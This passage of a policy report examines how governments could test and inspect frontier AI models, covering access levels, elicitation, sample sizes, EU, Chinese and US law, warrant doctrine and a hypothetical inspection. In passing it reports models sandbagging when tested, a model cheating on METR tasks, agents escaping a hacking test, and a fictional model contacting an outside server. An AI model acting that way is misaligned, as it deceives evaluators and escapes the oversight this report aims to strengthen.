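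| Activations and gradients | Search efficiently for inputs that cause failures; study what the network has learned | Whether it knows things it doesn't show, though these methods are still immature |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above on the government's own computers | The same, without relying on Company A's servers |

A tester with black-box access can prove that a model is capable of something. If Model X plans and runs an experiment and experts confirm the result, seeing the weights would add little to the proof. A failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the launch version may have refused, a filter may have cut off the answer, or the prompt may have been unclear, and an outside tester can't easily tell which. Casper and colleagues add that there are far too many possible inputs to search, so testers have to guess which ones matter. A developer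 that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum that an audit needs, partly because testers can easily query an AI system many times and the results match how it would behave in practice. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, while lobbying the EU on the AI Act. Casper and colleagues quote the company as saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. That position is reasonable for a product people already use, but it fits Model X badly because the determining body wants to know what Company A's staff can do with a helpful-only version and the company's own tools.

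The agency may not need to hold the weights, however. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, every testing technique that works with full white-box access also works this way. A copy would mainly give the agency independence. Company A could not watch the agency's prompts, limit their number or change the model halfway through, and ENISA would not have had to worry about exposing its own systems. But the agency would have to run the model on its own chips and protect the weights from theft.

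Two years after that paper, access had improved somewhat. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some outside testers now see a model's reasoning and get more time, but terms remain inconsistent and testers usually have days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private AI testing organization, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

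The EU's Code of Practice provides for testers to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information suits a significant jump in capability. They reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a step-change in capability or a deployment decision that depends on the results. A legal finding on whether Model X can automate AI research seems to belong in the last group.

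They count the use of a helpful-only model as black-box access, as long as the tester sees only its outputs. A law that granted "black-box access" could therefore mean either the launch version with all its filters or something close to what Company A's staff use. A statute that lists what the tester must be able to do would be safer.

Deeper access also carries risks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that testers may work out a model's size and architecture from token probabilities, and that a malicious tester could misuse a helpful-only version. They think companies can probably manage these risks with safeguards that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and escorts. They are less optimistic about cryptographic tools that would let testers analyse a model without seeing it, which are still too slow for very large computations.

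### Getting the model to show what it can do

Elicitation is probably the part of a test that takes the most skill. To find out whether Model X could improve a training method, a tester would start with a plain prompt and read the transcript to see where the model went wrong. The tester might then give it a tool for running code, some chips for experiments and a longer time limit, and let several copies check each other's work. If Model X still failed, the tester could fine-tune it on examples of solved problems. The tester has to run new attempts after each change, and the score often rises in steps.

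Company A's staff have used Model X daily and already know which prompts and tools work. A tester who has to rediscover them in a few weeks will tend to underestimate the model, so a law should require the company to hand over its best methods and internal test scores along with the model. The tester can then start by repeating one of the company's tests. If the tester's score is well below the company's, the tester isn't yet drawing out the model's full ability and shouldn't treat the model's failures on other tests as reliable evidence of what it can't do.

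Some of the testing has to happen in Company A's own systems, because a model trained on the company's codebase might look mediocre in an unfamiliar government environment.

A model may also perform below its ability when it detects that it is being tested. Fine-tuning it on correct answers can restore some of the lost performance, but this doesn't always work and requires deeper access to the model.

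A tester can always try another prompt during elicitation, but it can report how much its most recent work raised the score. If ten days of work raised Model X's score from 20% to 35% and the next ten raised it only to 37%, the tester may be near the limit of its methods, though someone with a better idea could still get a higher score.

### The exact version

Britain's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a network range, a simulated computer network for measuring hacking ability. One version finished the range in 3 of 10 runs, and the next finished it in 6 of 10. If a law set its threshold at finishing half the runs, only the later version would meet it.

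Ten runs are too few to be sure the later version was better. If both versions had been equally able, a gap this large in the later version's favour would have appeared by luck about 18% of the time. The institute would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. But it at least knew that it had two versions, whereas a tester with only the earlier one would have reported 30% and had no reason to doubt it.

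An agency's demand should therefore identify a checkpoint. The obvious choice is the version doing the most work inside the company on the day of the demand, and the agency should also be able to ask for any newer version before the test ends. To make the choice verifiable, Company A could compute a hash of each checkpoint's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and record it in the notice it files. A tester with a copy of the weights can compute the same fingerprint, but one who works through the company's servers has to trust the company or send somebody to check.

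Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access, meaning testers can keep using the same version after the developer moves on to a new one. Without it, nobody can repeat the test if Company A disputes the result.

### Reading the transcripts

METR measures a model's abilities by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In some runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. METR's estimate for the model was 11 hours when it counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

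Eleven hours is about a day and a half of work, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. If a statute set its threshold at tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol crossed it would depend on how the cheating was scored.

If a model cheats on a task, scoring the run as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have managed the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits it with work it didn't do. The tester needs the transcripts to find the affected runs, close the loophole and run the task again. An agency that received only a table of final scores from Company A might not know that any runs were affected.

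Even a single 24-hour attempt can produce more text than one person could read in a month, so testers have to use software to find suspicious passages and will miss some.

### How many attempts a finding needs

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose Model X succeeds 5% of the time. In 10 attempts, the chance that a tester sees it succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. More often than not, the tester would see ten failures and might wrongly conclude that Model X cannot do the task. Raising the chance to 95% would take 59 attempts.

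| True success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 26% | 95% | 10 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate after a run of failures. If Model X fails ten times in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that it succeeds less than about 26% of the time, because a higher success rate would produce ten straight failures less than 5% of the time. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10). For larger numbers of straight failures, n, the limit is roughly 3/n.

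These figures assume the attempts are independent. If all ten failed because the tester forgot to give Model X a tool it needed, they provide little more evidence than one attempt. The figures also apply only to the method the tester used, and better elicitation could raise the true success rate.

Whether a 5% success rate matters depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. If 5,000 copies of Model X each tried to make a training method cheaper, about 250 would succeed, and Company A could find them by measuring each method's cost. But if an expert needed a week to check each proposal, Company A would need about 20 weeks of expert time to find each good one. An agency should ask how the company checks Model X's work before deciding how many attempts to make.

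### What 30 or 45 days can establish

Suppose testers get Model X 30 days before its launch. They spend five days connecting their tools and confirming the version, ten on elicitation with practice tasks, seven on the final runs, and eight on reading transcripts, rescoring and writing. Each attempt at a research task takes 24 hours, and Company A lets the testers run ten copies at once, so they can make 70 attempts during the final runs.

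Testers with 70 attempts could use them all on one task. If every attempt failed, they could put the model's success rate on that task below about 4%, but they would learn nothing about the rest of AI research. If they instead made seven attempts at each of ten tasks, seven failures on any one task would still be consistent with a true success rate of 35%.

With 45 days, the testers could spend the extra 15 on final runs and make 220 attempts, which would bring the limit for a single task down to about 1.4%. They could reach nearly the same limit by running 30 copies during the original seven days, because attempts can run at the same time. A law could therefore make up for a short testing period by requiring the company to supply enough computation.

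Running more copies of Model X can't speed up the parts of a test that have to happen in order. Testers must see one method fail before they can design a better one, and a research project that takes the model ten days can't be finished in seven. Testers would do better to use the extra 15 days for another round of elicitation and a few long projects, which are closer to what "automating AI research" means than anything a model can finish in a day.

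Thirty days is enough to find a strong capability. If Model X succeeds at a task half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one success. Neither 30 nor 45 days is enough to show that Model X can't automate AI research, because the testers will have tried only a few tasks with the methods they had time to develop. The burden of proof therefore matters. If the agency has to prove that the model crosses the threshold, a short test will miss some models that do. If Company A has to prove that it doesn't, the company can draw on evidence from its four months of internal use, and the government's test can check that evidence.

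### Europe's power to test

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a general-purpose model when the answers to an information request under Article 91 aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing. The Commission can request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to allow fine-tuning or a study of activations, though the article doesn't mention weights and no court has interpreted it.

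The Commission must give reasons for its request and set a deadline for access. The maximum fine for refusing is the same as under Article 91, or about $1.5 billion for Company A. Article 92 doesn't limit how long a test can last, so the Commission could in principle run several rounds of elicitation.

The scientific panel, which has up to 60 members, can prompt such a test by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint panel members or other independent experts to carry out the test. But the panel can raise an alert only about a model it knows exists, and Model X's existence might not be public for four months. As with Article 91, lawyers could dispute whether the power covers a model still in development.

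The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers report, according to the German trade news site etailment, which cites the technology outlet Heise. A spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but did not say which versions it would test. Security will be a serious part of the work, because OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own hacking test, and a government that tests models with their safeguards off will face the same danger.

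### China's assessment before public release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment before release and to register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone to do it. Officials then review the file and put their own questions to the model. During an inspection, the provider must also explain its training data and how its algorithm works.

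Under a 2024 technical document, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The listed risks are mostly about content, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The assessment therefore measures how the model usually behaves, while a capability threshold concerns the most it can do. A model that could automate AI research might pass without giving any unacceptable answers.

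The measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover Model X during its four months of internal use. Still, China's experience suggests that a government can examine many models before release when each examination is short and standardized.

### The American testing bills

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require developers to give the government access for testing. The bills differ most in how much access they require and what happens after the test.

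The oldest of the testing bills is AIREA, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. PYMNTS (2025) reported that it would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. The bill also defines superintelligence and directs the programme to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it, which brings AIREA closer than the other testing bills to the question a determining body would have to answer.

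The earlier of Democratic Senator Mark Warner's two bills, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the NSA the deepest access. At least 21 days before introducing a frontier model into commerce, a developer would have to hand over the weights and the configuration files and software needed to run them. The definition covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" dangerous levels of performance, so testers would have good reason to fine-tune a model before clearing it, although 21 days leaves little time for that.

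A new board in the Commerce Department would develop the tests used to decide which capabilities count. Developers would have to submit their models to the NSA for testing, but following its advice afterward would be voluntary. A developer that failed to submit a model would have seven days to withdraw the model from the market and give the NSA access. After that, the fine would be at least $100,000 a day, which is less than 0.1% of Company A's daily revenue.

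Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would give the government 45 days of access. He introduced it with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

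The American AI Security Act, a House bill, would give the NSA 30 days to test a model, or 60 with an extension. The Commerce Department would write the rules on which models are covered, MeriTalk reports. The tests would look for capabilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That list doesn't include AI research, so the NSA could test a model for 60 days without checking whether it can build its own successor.

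If each testing period ended on the day Model X launched, testers would get the model on day 99 under Warner's earlier bill, day 90 under the House bill and day 75 under the 45-day bill. Company A's staff would already have been using it for 11 to 14 weeks. AIREA sets no fixed period but also applies at deployment.

Two other proposals could reach further into those weeks. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and require companies that build advanced AI to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, which also considers the bill unlikely to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and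 would require developers to give qualified testers the access they need. The framework is only an outline, but Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and may chair it from January.

Senators were also negotiating a broader bill that autumn. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would let the government block the release of some models, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

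### Whether governments have the people and the chips

Opponents of compulsory testing can reasonably object that governments lack the staff and computing power to do it. Computing power is the smaller problem. If each copy of Model X needs its own server with eight accelerators, the 70 attempts would use 13,440 accelerator-hours, which would cost about $27,000 at $2 an hour. If Model X needed ten times as many chips, the cost would be about $270,000. Fine-tuning with a thousandth of the computation used to train the model would add about $190,000.

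These sums are small next to the $100 million a year that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would authorize for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The agency could also test on the developer's servers, as Article 92 allows, and a law could then make the developer supply the computing power. Warner's earlier bill instead directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under Biden's revoked 2023 executive order.

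Skilled staff are much harder to get. If a test takes ten people 45 days, one team can do about eight a year. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each produced four versions a year that deserved a full test, the agency would need three teams, or 30 people. These people would have to understand elicitation well enough to match the companies' own engineers, and the companies can pay far more. The same work would take about three-quarters of the safety staff at the EU's AI Office.

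The agency can reduce its workload by giving most versions a short standard test and saving the full test for those that do unusually well or that staff already use heavily. It can also bring in outside experts. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies, too, may be short of people who can set up secure access for testers, and suggest appointing a single liaison for each evaluation.

A staff shortage does the most damage when the law sets a deadline for the test. Because the House bill allows release once the government misses its deadline, an understaffed NSA would let models through by default. If the law instead barred release until the review was complete, the same shortage would delay harmless models for months. Congress could avoid some of this by allowing release at the deadline while the agency keeps its access and continues the test. That would be acceptable for a model that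 stays on Company A's servers, because the company could still withdraw it. If Company A planned to publish the weights, the agency would need the results before release, because nobody could withdraw the copies.

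## On-site inspection and resident supervisors

An agency that has read Company A's documents and tested Model X through an interface still can't confirm on its own that it tested the version engineers use, that it received complete logs, or that no other model is running on the same chips. The agency's inspectors could check much of this on site.

Inspectors on site could start with the scheduler, the program that assigns work to the accelerators, to see which models are currently running. They could choose entries from the raw logs and compare them with the company's reports. They could also question engineers at their screens and ask to see the record behind any unclear answer. To test the security controls, they could, for example, have an employee without permission try to copy a file from where the model weights are stored.

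Regular visits would also let one person follow events that a company's teams handle separately. An inspector who had followed all the warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion might have connected them, though she might equally have accepted the explanations that satisfied the company's specialists.

METR's researchers have desks at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic invited them. A government inspector needs a legal right to enter without the company's consent, and the US Constitution limits how Congress can grant that right.

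### The warrant for a routine inspection

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and requires probable cause for a warrant. In a criminal investigation, this means police must give a judge good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Most routine inspections could not meet that standard because nobody suspects the businesses being inspected.

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), after San Francisco prosecuted a tenant for refusing to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Court held that the inspectors needed a warrant but lowered the standard for getting one. According to TMCEC's *Camara v SF Mun Court* (2023), a case summary from a training centre for Texas municipal courts, inspectors have to show that the building meets reasonable standards for inspecting an area, and those standards can depend on the passage of time. On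 the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court also required a warrant procedure for commercial premises that the owner won't open voluntarily.

*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied these rules to a federal inspectorate. In September 1975, a workplace safety inspector visited a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The statute allowed warrantless inspections, but the Court held that provision unconstitutional.

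The warrant the Court required is now called an administrative warrant. The agency can get one by showing that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how often it inspects each kind of workplace. The warrant also sets out for the owner what the inspectors may look at. The Court added in a footnote that this limit matters particularly for documents, and it rejected the government's claim that inspectors could search a wide range of company records without a warrant.

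The government argued that owners would hide violations while the inspector went to court. The Court answered that an inspector who is refused entry could get a warrant without the owner's knowledge (*ex parte*) and return unannounced.

A plan for AI developers could require four visits a year, on randomly drawn dates, to every company that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The agency would show the judge the rule and the draw, and would not need to suspect Company A of anything. If the dates were drawn independently, the chance of at least one visit during Model X's four months of internal use would be 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. With two visits a year, it would be about 56%.

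The agency should have its warrant ready before the visit. In the Barlow case, the first court order to admit the inspector came 110 days after the refusal, mainly because the government took three months to go to court. At that pace, if Company A turned inspectors away on day 10, the order would come on day 120, when Model X launches.

### Industries that inspectors can enter without a warrant

The Court has allowed warrantless inspections in a few industries that the government already supervises closely. It included liquor in 1970 and firearms in 1972, reasoning in the firearms case that a dealer who accepts a federal licence knows to expect inspections.

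In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of mines. The mine safety law required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines, and it told owners which standards they had to meet. Inspectors could not force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to sue, and the court could then protect any unusual privacy interest. A quarry company objected that the government had regulated quarries only since 1966. The Court replied that how pervasive and regular the regulation was mattered more than how long it had existed, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspections.

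*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a much less dangerous business. Police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither, so they checked the identification numbers on his stock and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for warrantless inspections in a closely regulated industry:

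- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute must protect the owner as a warrant would, by making clear that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

These conditions apply only after a court has found that the industry is closely regulated. New York required junkyards to register, pay a fee, keep records and display their registration number, with criminal penalties for some breaches. The state had also regulated older kinds of junk shop for well over a century. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *New York v. Burger*, objected that the majority had found pervasive regulation "in the barest of administrative schemes".

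The Court narrowed the category in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the requirement, five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment.

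The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. The majority answered that the Court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years and that hotels, unlike those four, are not inherently dangerous. It also held that the ordinance would have failed the *Burger* test even if hotels were closely regulated, partly because officers could choose which hotels to search and when. Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, on the day of the decision, that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine.

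Lower courts have since reached different conclusions about whether particular industries are closely regulated. A federal appeals court held in 2016 that producers of sexually explicit films were not, although federal law required them to keep records of performers' ages. The federal appeals court that covers California held in 2021 that the state's massage parlours were closely regulated.

### Whether frontier AI could qualify

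The best argument for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry is that it is dangerous. The majority in *Patel* looked for "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's production systems. The Court's discussion of nuclear power in *Dewey* answers the objection that AI regulation is too new, because the Court rejected a test under which new industries could never be subject to warrantless inspection.

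Surprise also matters at least as much in AI inspections as in mine inspections, where Congress worried that owners would hide hazards if they knew an inspector was coming. Company A could revoke Model X's permissions with a few commands and restore them after the inspectors left. Regular inspections are also feasible because there are so few frontier developers.

Existing law weighs against treating AI development as a closely regulated industry. No American developer needs a licence to train a model. California and New York require published frameworks, periodic summaries and incident reports, which is less than New York required of the junkyard owner in *New York v. Burger*.

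Congress probably couldn't solve this by adding an inspection clause and calling the industry closely regulated. The majority in *Patel* said that Los Angeles had "wisely" not argued that its inspection rule made hotels closely regulated. Stanford Law School's commentary *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that readers may find the "closely regulated" doctrine tautological, since part of the reasoning is that a heavily regulated business has little privacy left to protect.

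Inspecting Company A would also differ from inspecting a gun shop or a junkyard. In *Barlow's*, the Court explained the exception on the ground that an owner in such an industry can't reasonably expect privacy over the firm's stock. An inspector at Company A would mostly look at information rather than stock, including unpublished research, staff messages and possibly customers' conversations.

A court today would almost certainly not treat frontier AI as closely regulated. If Congress required a licence and set detailed standards for security, testing and record-keeping, the argument for doing so would be much stronger, but a judge who read *Patel* strictly could still reject it. In any case, the federal exception would not be enough for a state inspectorate in New York, because the state's highest court rejected it under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), according to a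 note to an online copy of *New York v. Burger*.

### A statute that works without the exception

Congress can avoid betting on the outcome by writing a law that would survive even if frontier AI counted as an ordinary business. The cases suggest what it would need:

- **Review before punishment.** Company A could object to a judge or other neutral official, and fines would start only after a ruling. The statute could require that ruling within two days.
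- **Warrants on neutral criteria.** The statute would set the frequency of visits and let the agency get a warrant without notifying the company. Specific evidence, such as a complaint from an employee, would justify an extra visit.
- **A duty to preserve evidence.** The majority in *Patel* accepted that officers who suspect tampering may guard a hotel's records until a hearing. For Model X, an order could stop the deletion of logs and checkpoints as soon as inspectors ask to enter.
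- **A list of records.** The warrant would name the scheduler logs, access logs, security alerts and other records that inspectors may examine, and would exclude customers' conversations.
- **A court order after refusal.** As in the mine safety law, inspectors would not break in. The agency would ask a court for entry, and the court could protect trade secrets, as one did in a mining case by ordering inspectors to keep them confidential.

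Inspectors would rarely need all of this, because an inspection requires no warrant if the owner consents, and the Court observed in *Barlow's* that most businesses could be expected to do so. The Constitution also allows entry without a warrant in an emergency, which might apply if Model X were attacking other computers at that moment. But the agency would have to know about the attack, and in July even OpenAI didn't know that one was happening.

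A duty as broad as the one in the Sanders and Casar bill would need a review procedure like this one to survive a challenge under *Patel*, unless frontier AI counted as a closely regulated industry.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

An inspector who makes four one-day visits a year sees a company on only those days. American regulators monitor nuclear power plants and the largest banks much more closely, with the same people watching the same company for years.

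| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Examiners of the largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | At least two at each of 54 plants | 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014 |
| Access | A rent-free office on site and the same freedom of movement as plant employees; staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived | Almost any document, internal meetings and staff; daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports |
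| Powers | Report violations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a shutdown; inspectors do not run the plant | Informal advice, formal demands for changes, fines and restrictions on business |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, tends to station staff permanently at large ones, while British regulators tend not to. Supervisors spend most of their time reading the bank's regular reports, then choose a few subjects each year for closer examination. A federal statute lets banks give regulators legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, and Congress could adopt the same rule for AI developers' memos about unreleased models.

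Both systems have failed badly. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant while the hole grew. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down earlier to check for cracks like those found in similar lids, but let it run for several more weeks. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the financial impact on the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

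Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory warnings about its safety, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had not pushed it hard enough to fix the ones they found.

These cases suggest that stationing supervisors at Company A may not be enough to solve the problem. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had much of the information but did not act on it firmly enough. At Davis-Besse, people with every right to inspect the plant missed damage that had been growing for years.

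### The case for supervising AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for bringing something like bank supervision to AI. He defines supervision as public servants' power to obtain non-public information without opening an investigation, combined with discretion over how to respond, from giving private advice to delaying a launch.

Under his proposal, Congress would prohibit companies from training models above a computation threshold unless they submitted to supervision. Company A would therefore be supervised before Model X existed. Supervisors would read its regular reports, ask for more information when something worried them, and observe internal meetings. They could learn about jumps in capability before the public did and see how Company A used Model X internally. This makes his proposal better suited to internal deployment than a test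 shortly before release.

Wills argues that rigid rules would soon go out of date and that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Supervision would let the government build expertise now and intervene later if it found a reason. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the dangers of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

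Michael Bennett later built on this with a proposal for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which regulators would monitor developers all the time and a team would stay with each company long enough to understand how it works. He thinks the expense of this approach is justified in nuclear power and finance because accidents cost so much and there are few firms to watch. He estimates that three to six American companies are at the AI frontier.

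Bennett doesn't think supervisors need to be stationed on site, since most of the evidence at an AI company is digital. They would read routine reports and automated data feeds remotely and visit for closer work, especially tests that need access to the model's weights. If six companies each had a team as large as those at the biggest banks, the government would need 90 to 120 supervisors. Two resident inspectors per company would require only 12 people, but they could examine very little of what a frontier developer produces.

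He also expects supervisors to have little interest in training algorithms, which companies guard closely. That may be right for a safety supervisor, but if a determining body has to decide whether Model X can automate AI research, a training method that Model X invented could be its most important evidence.

Bank supervisors also spend much of their effort checking whether a bank manages its risks well, and largely leave the risks themselves to the bank. Even if Company A had excellent procedures for handling a model that has crossed the threshold, the determining body would still have to find that the model had crossed it.

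### Discretion and closeness to the company

Supervision is useful because supervisors can ask for anything and promise confidentiality, but these two features also cause its worst problems. Supervisors can burden a company they dislike with requests, and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether they are too harsh or too lenient. Wills concedes that this conflicts with rule-of-law principles and could lead to arbitrary decisions. After the secret dealings of summer 2026, AI companies have good reason to take this danger seriously.

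Giving supervisors discretion over which logs to read is fairly easy to defend, because a company can ask a court to narrow a demand and mainly loses time. Letting them decide whether a model can launch is much harder to defend, because a delay of a few weeks could cost the company billions of dollars and an appeal might come too late. A law could grant supervisors only the first kind of discretion and let a separate body make findings under published criteria.

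Bennett would probably oppose this split, since he argues that supervisors who can't punish become well-informed spectators. But supervisors could still have the power to punish refusals and false answers without a say over the launch.

Supervisors who work closely with a firm can also become too deferential to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision. He found that staff deferred too readily to the banks, and one employee told him that this had set in within weeks of starting the job. AI supervisors would face similar pressure, because developers would know more than they do and could offer them much better-paid jobs.

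Bennett lists remedies from Wills's paper, including:

- moving supervisors to another company at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised;
- examining one issue at several companies at once;
- appointing somebody to argue against the team's conclusions.

Five years may be too long for a supervisor to stay at a company that trains a new model every few months, but frequent rotation would waste very scarce expertise. Examining one issue across companies seems better suited to findings about AI capabilities. A single team measuring how much research AI does at all six companies could apply the same standard to each and would depend less on any one company for its understanding.

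Continuous data feeds carry a legal risk that occasional visits don't. In January 2019, a federal judge relied partly on *Patel* to block a New York City law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over detailed data about their hosts every month. An AI statute could reduce this risk by specifying the data precisely and letting companies challenge the demand before the feed starts.

### Powers of entry in Europe

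In competition cases, European Commission inspectors may enter a company's offices, copy records, seal rooms and ask employees to explain documents. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over very large online platforms.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models contain nothing comparable. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets the Commission enter a provider's premises. The July 2026 amendments introduced the inspections under Article 75a, but the AI systems they cover, according to Mondaq's briefing, are mainly products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The EU therefore appears to have no power to enter a company's premises simply because it provides a model.

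An inspection of a product might also extend to an unreleased model. Suppose the AI Office visited Company A's Dublin office to examine its chatbot and found engineers using Model X in a coding tool. The AI Office could argue that the tool is also an AI system, put into service for the company's own use. Company A would reply that Model X is still in development. No court has settled the question.

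Company A keeps most of its staff and chips in the United States, where the Commission has no right to enter premises, but the Commission may be able to reach some records from Europe. In 2024, under its rules on foreign subsidies, it inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. A judge at the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. If Company A's Dublin staff could open Model X's logs, the Commission might demand them in the same way, provided it had the power to inspect.

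### A day at Company A

Suppose that Congress has passed a statute with the safeguards above and that an inspection is randomly scheduled for day 60 of Model X's internal use. Two inspectors go to Company A's main office and two to its data centre. They have a warrant, and Company A's lawyers let them in without asking a judge to review it.

The inspectors first ask an engineer to show them the scheduler, before anyone has time to change what is running. It accounts for all 100,000 accelerators:

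- 38,000 are serving customers;
- 40,000 are running 5,000 copies of Model X for staff, at eight accelerators per copy;
- 16,000 are running experiments;
- 6,000 are idle or under repair.

Company A's latest notice listed 4,000 copies of Model X. An engineer explains that the other 1,000 are a version that her team trained further on the company's code three weeks ago. The team treats it as the same model, but the fingerprint of its weights doesn't match the one in the notice. The inspectors record it as a separate version, which Company A must now add to the register.

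At the data centre, the other two inspectors check whether the scheduler's records are accurate. Company A has 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each. The inspectors pick 300 servers at random and compute the fingerprint of the model loaded on each. If 1% of the servers were running something the scheduler didn't show, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a forgotten checkpoint were running on only two servers, as might easily happen, the chance of finding it would be less than 5%.

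They also read the electricity meter for the hall with the idle chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 6,000 working accelerators would draw about 8 megawatts. The meter shows less than 1 megawatt, which fits the company's account.

The rest of the day goes into comparing records with what Company A has reported.

| Request | Comparison | What the inspectors record |
|---|---|---|
| All security alerts from two weeks that the inspectors choose | The company's incident reports | One unreported alert from day 41, when a copy of Model X tried to contact an outside server |
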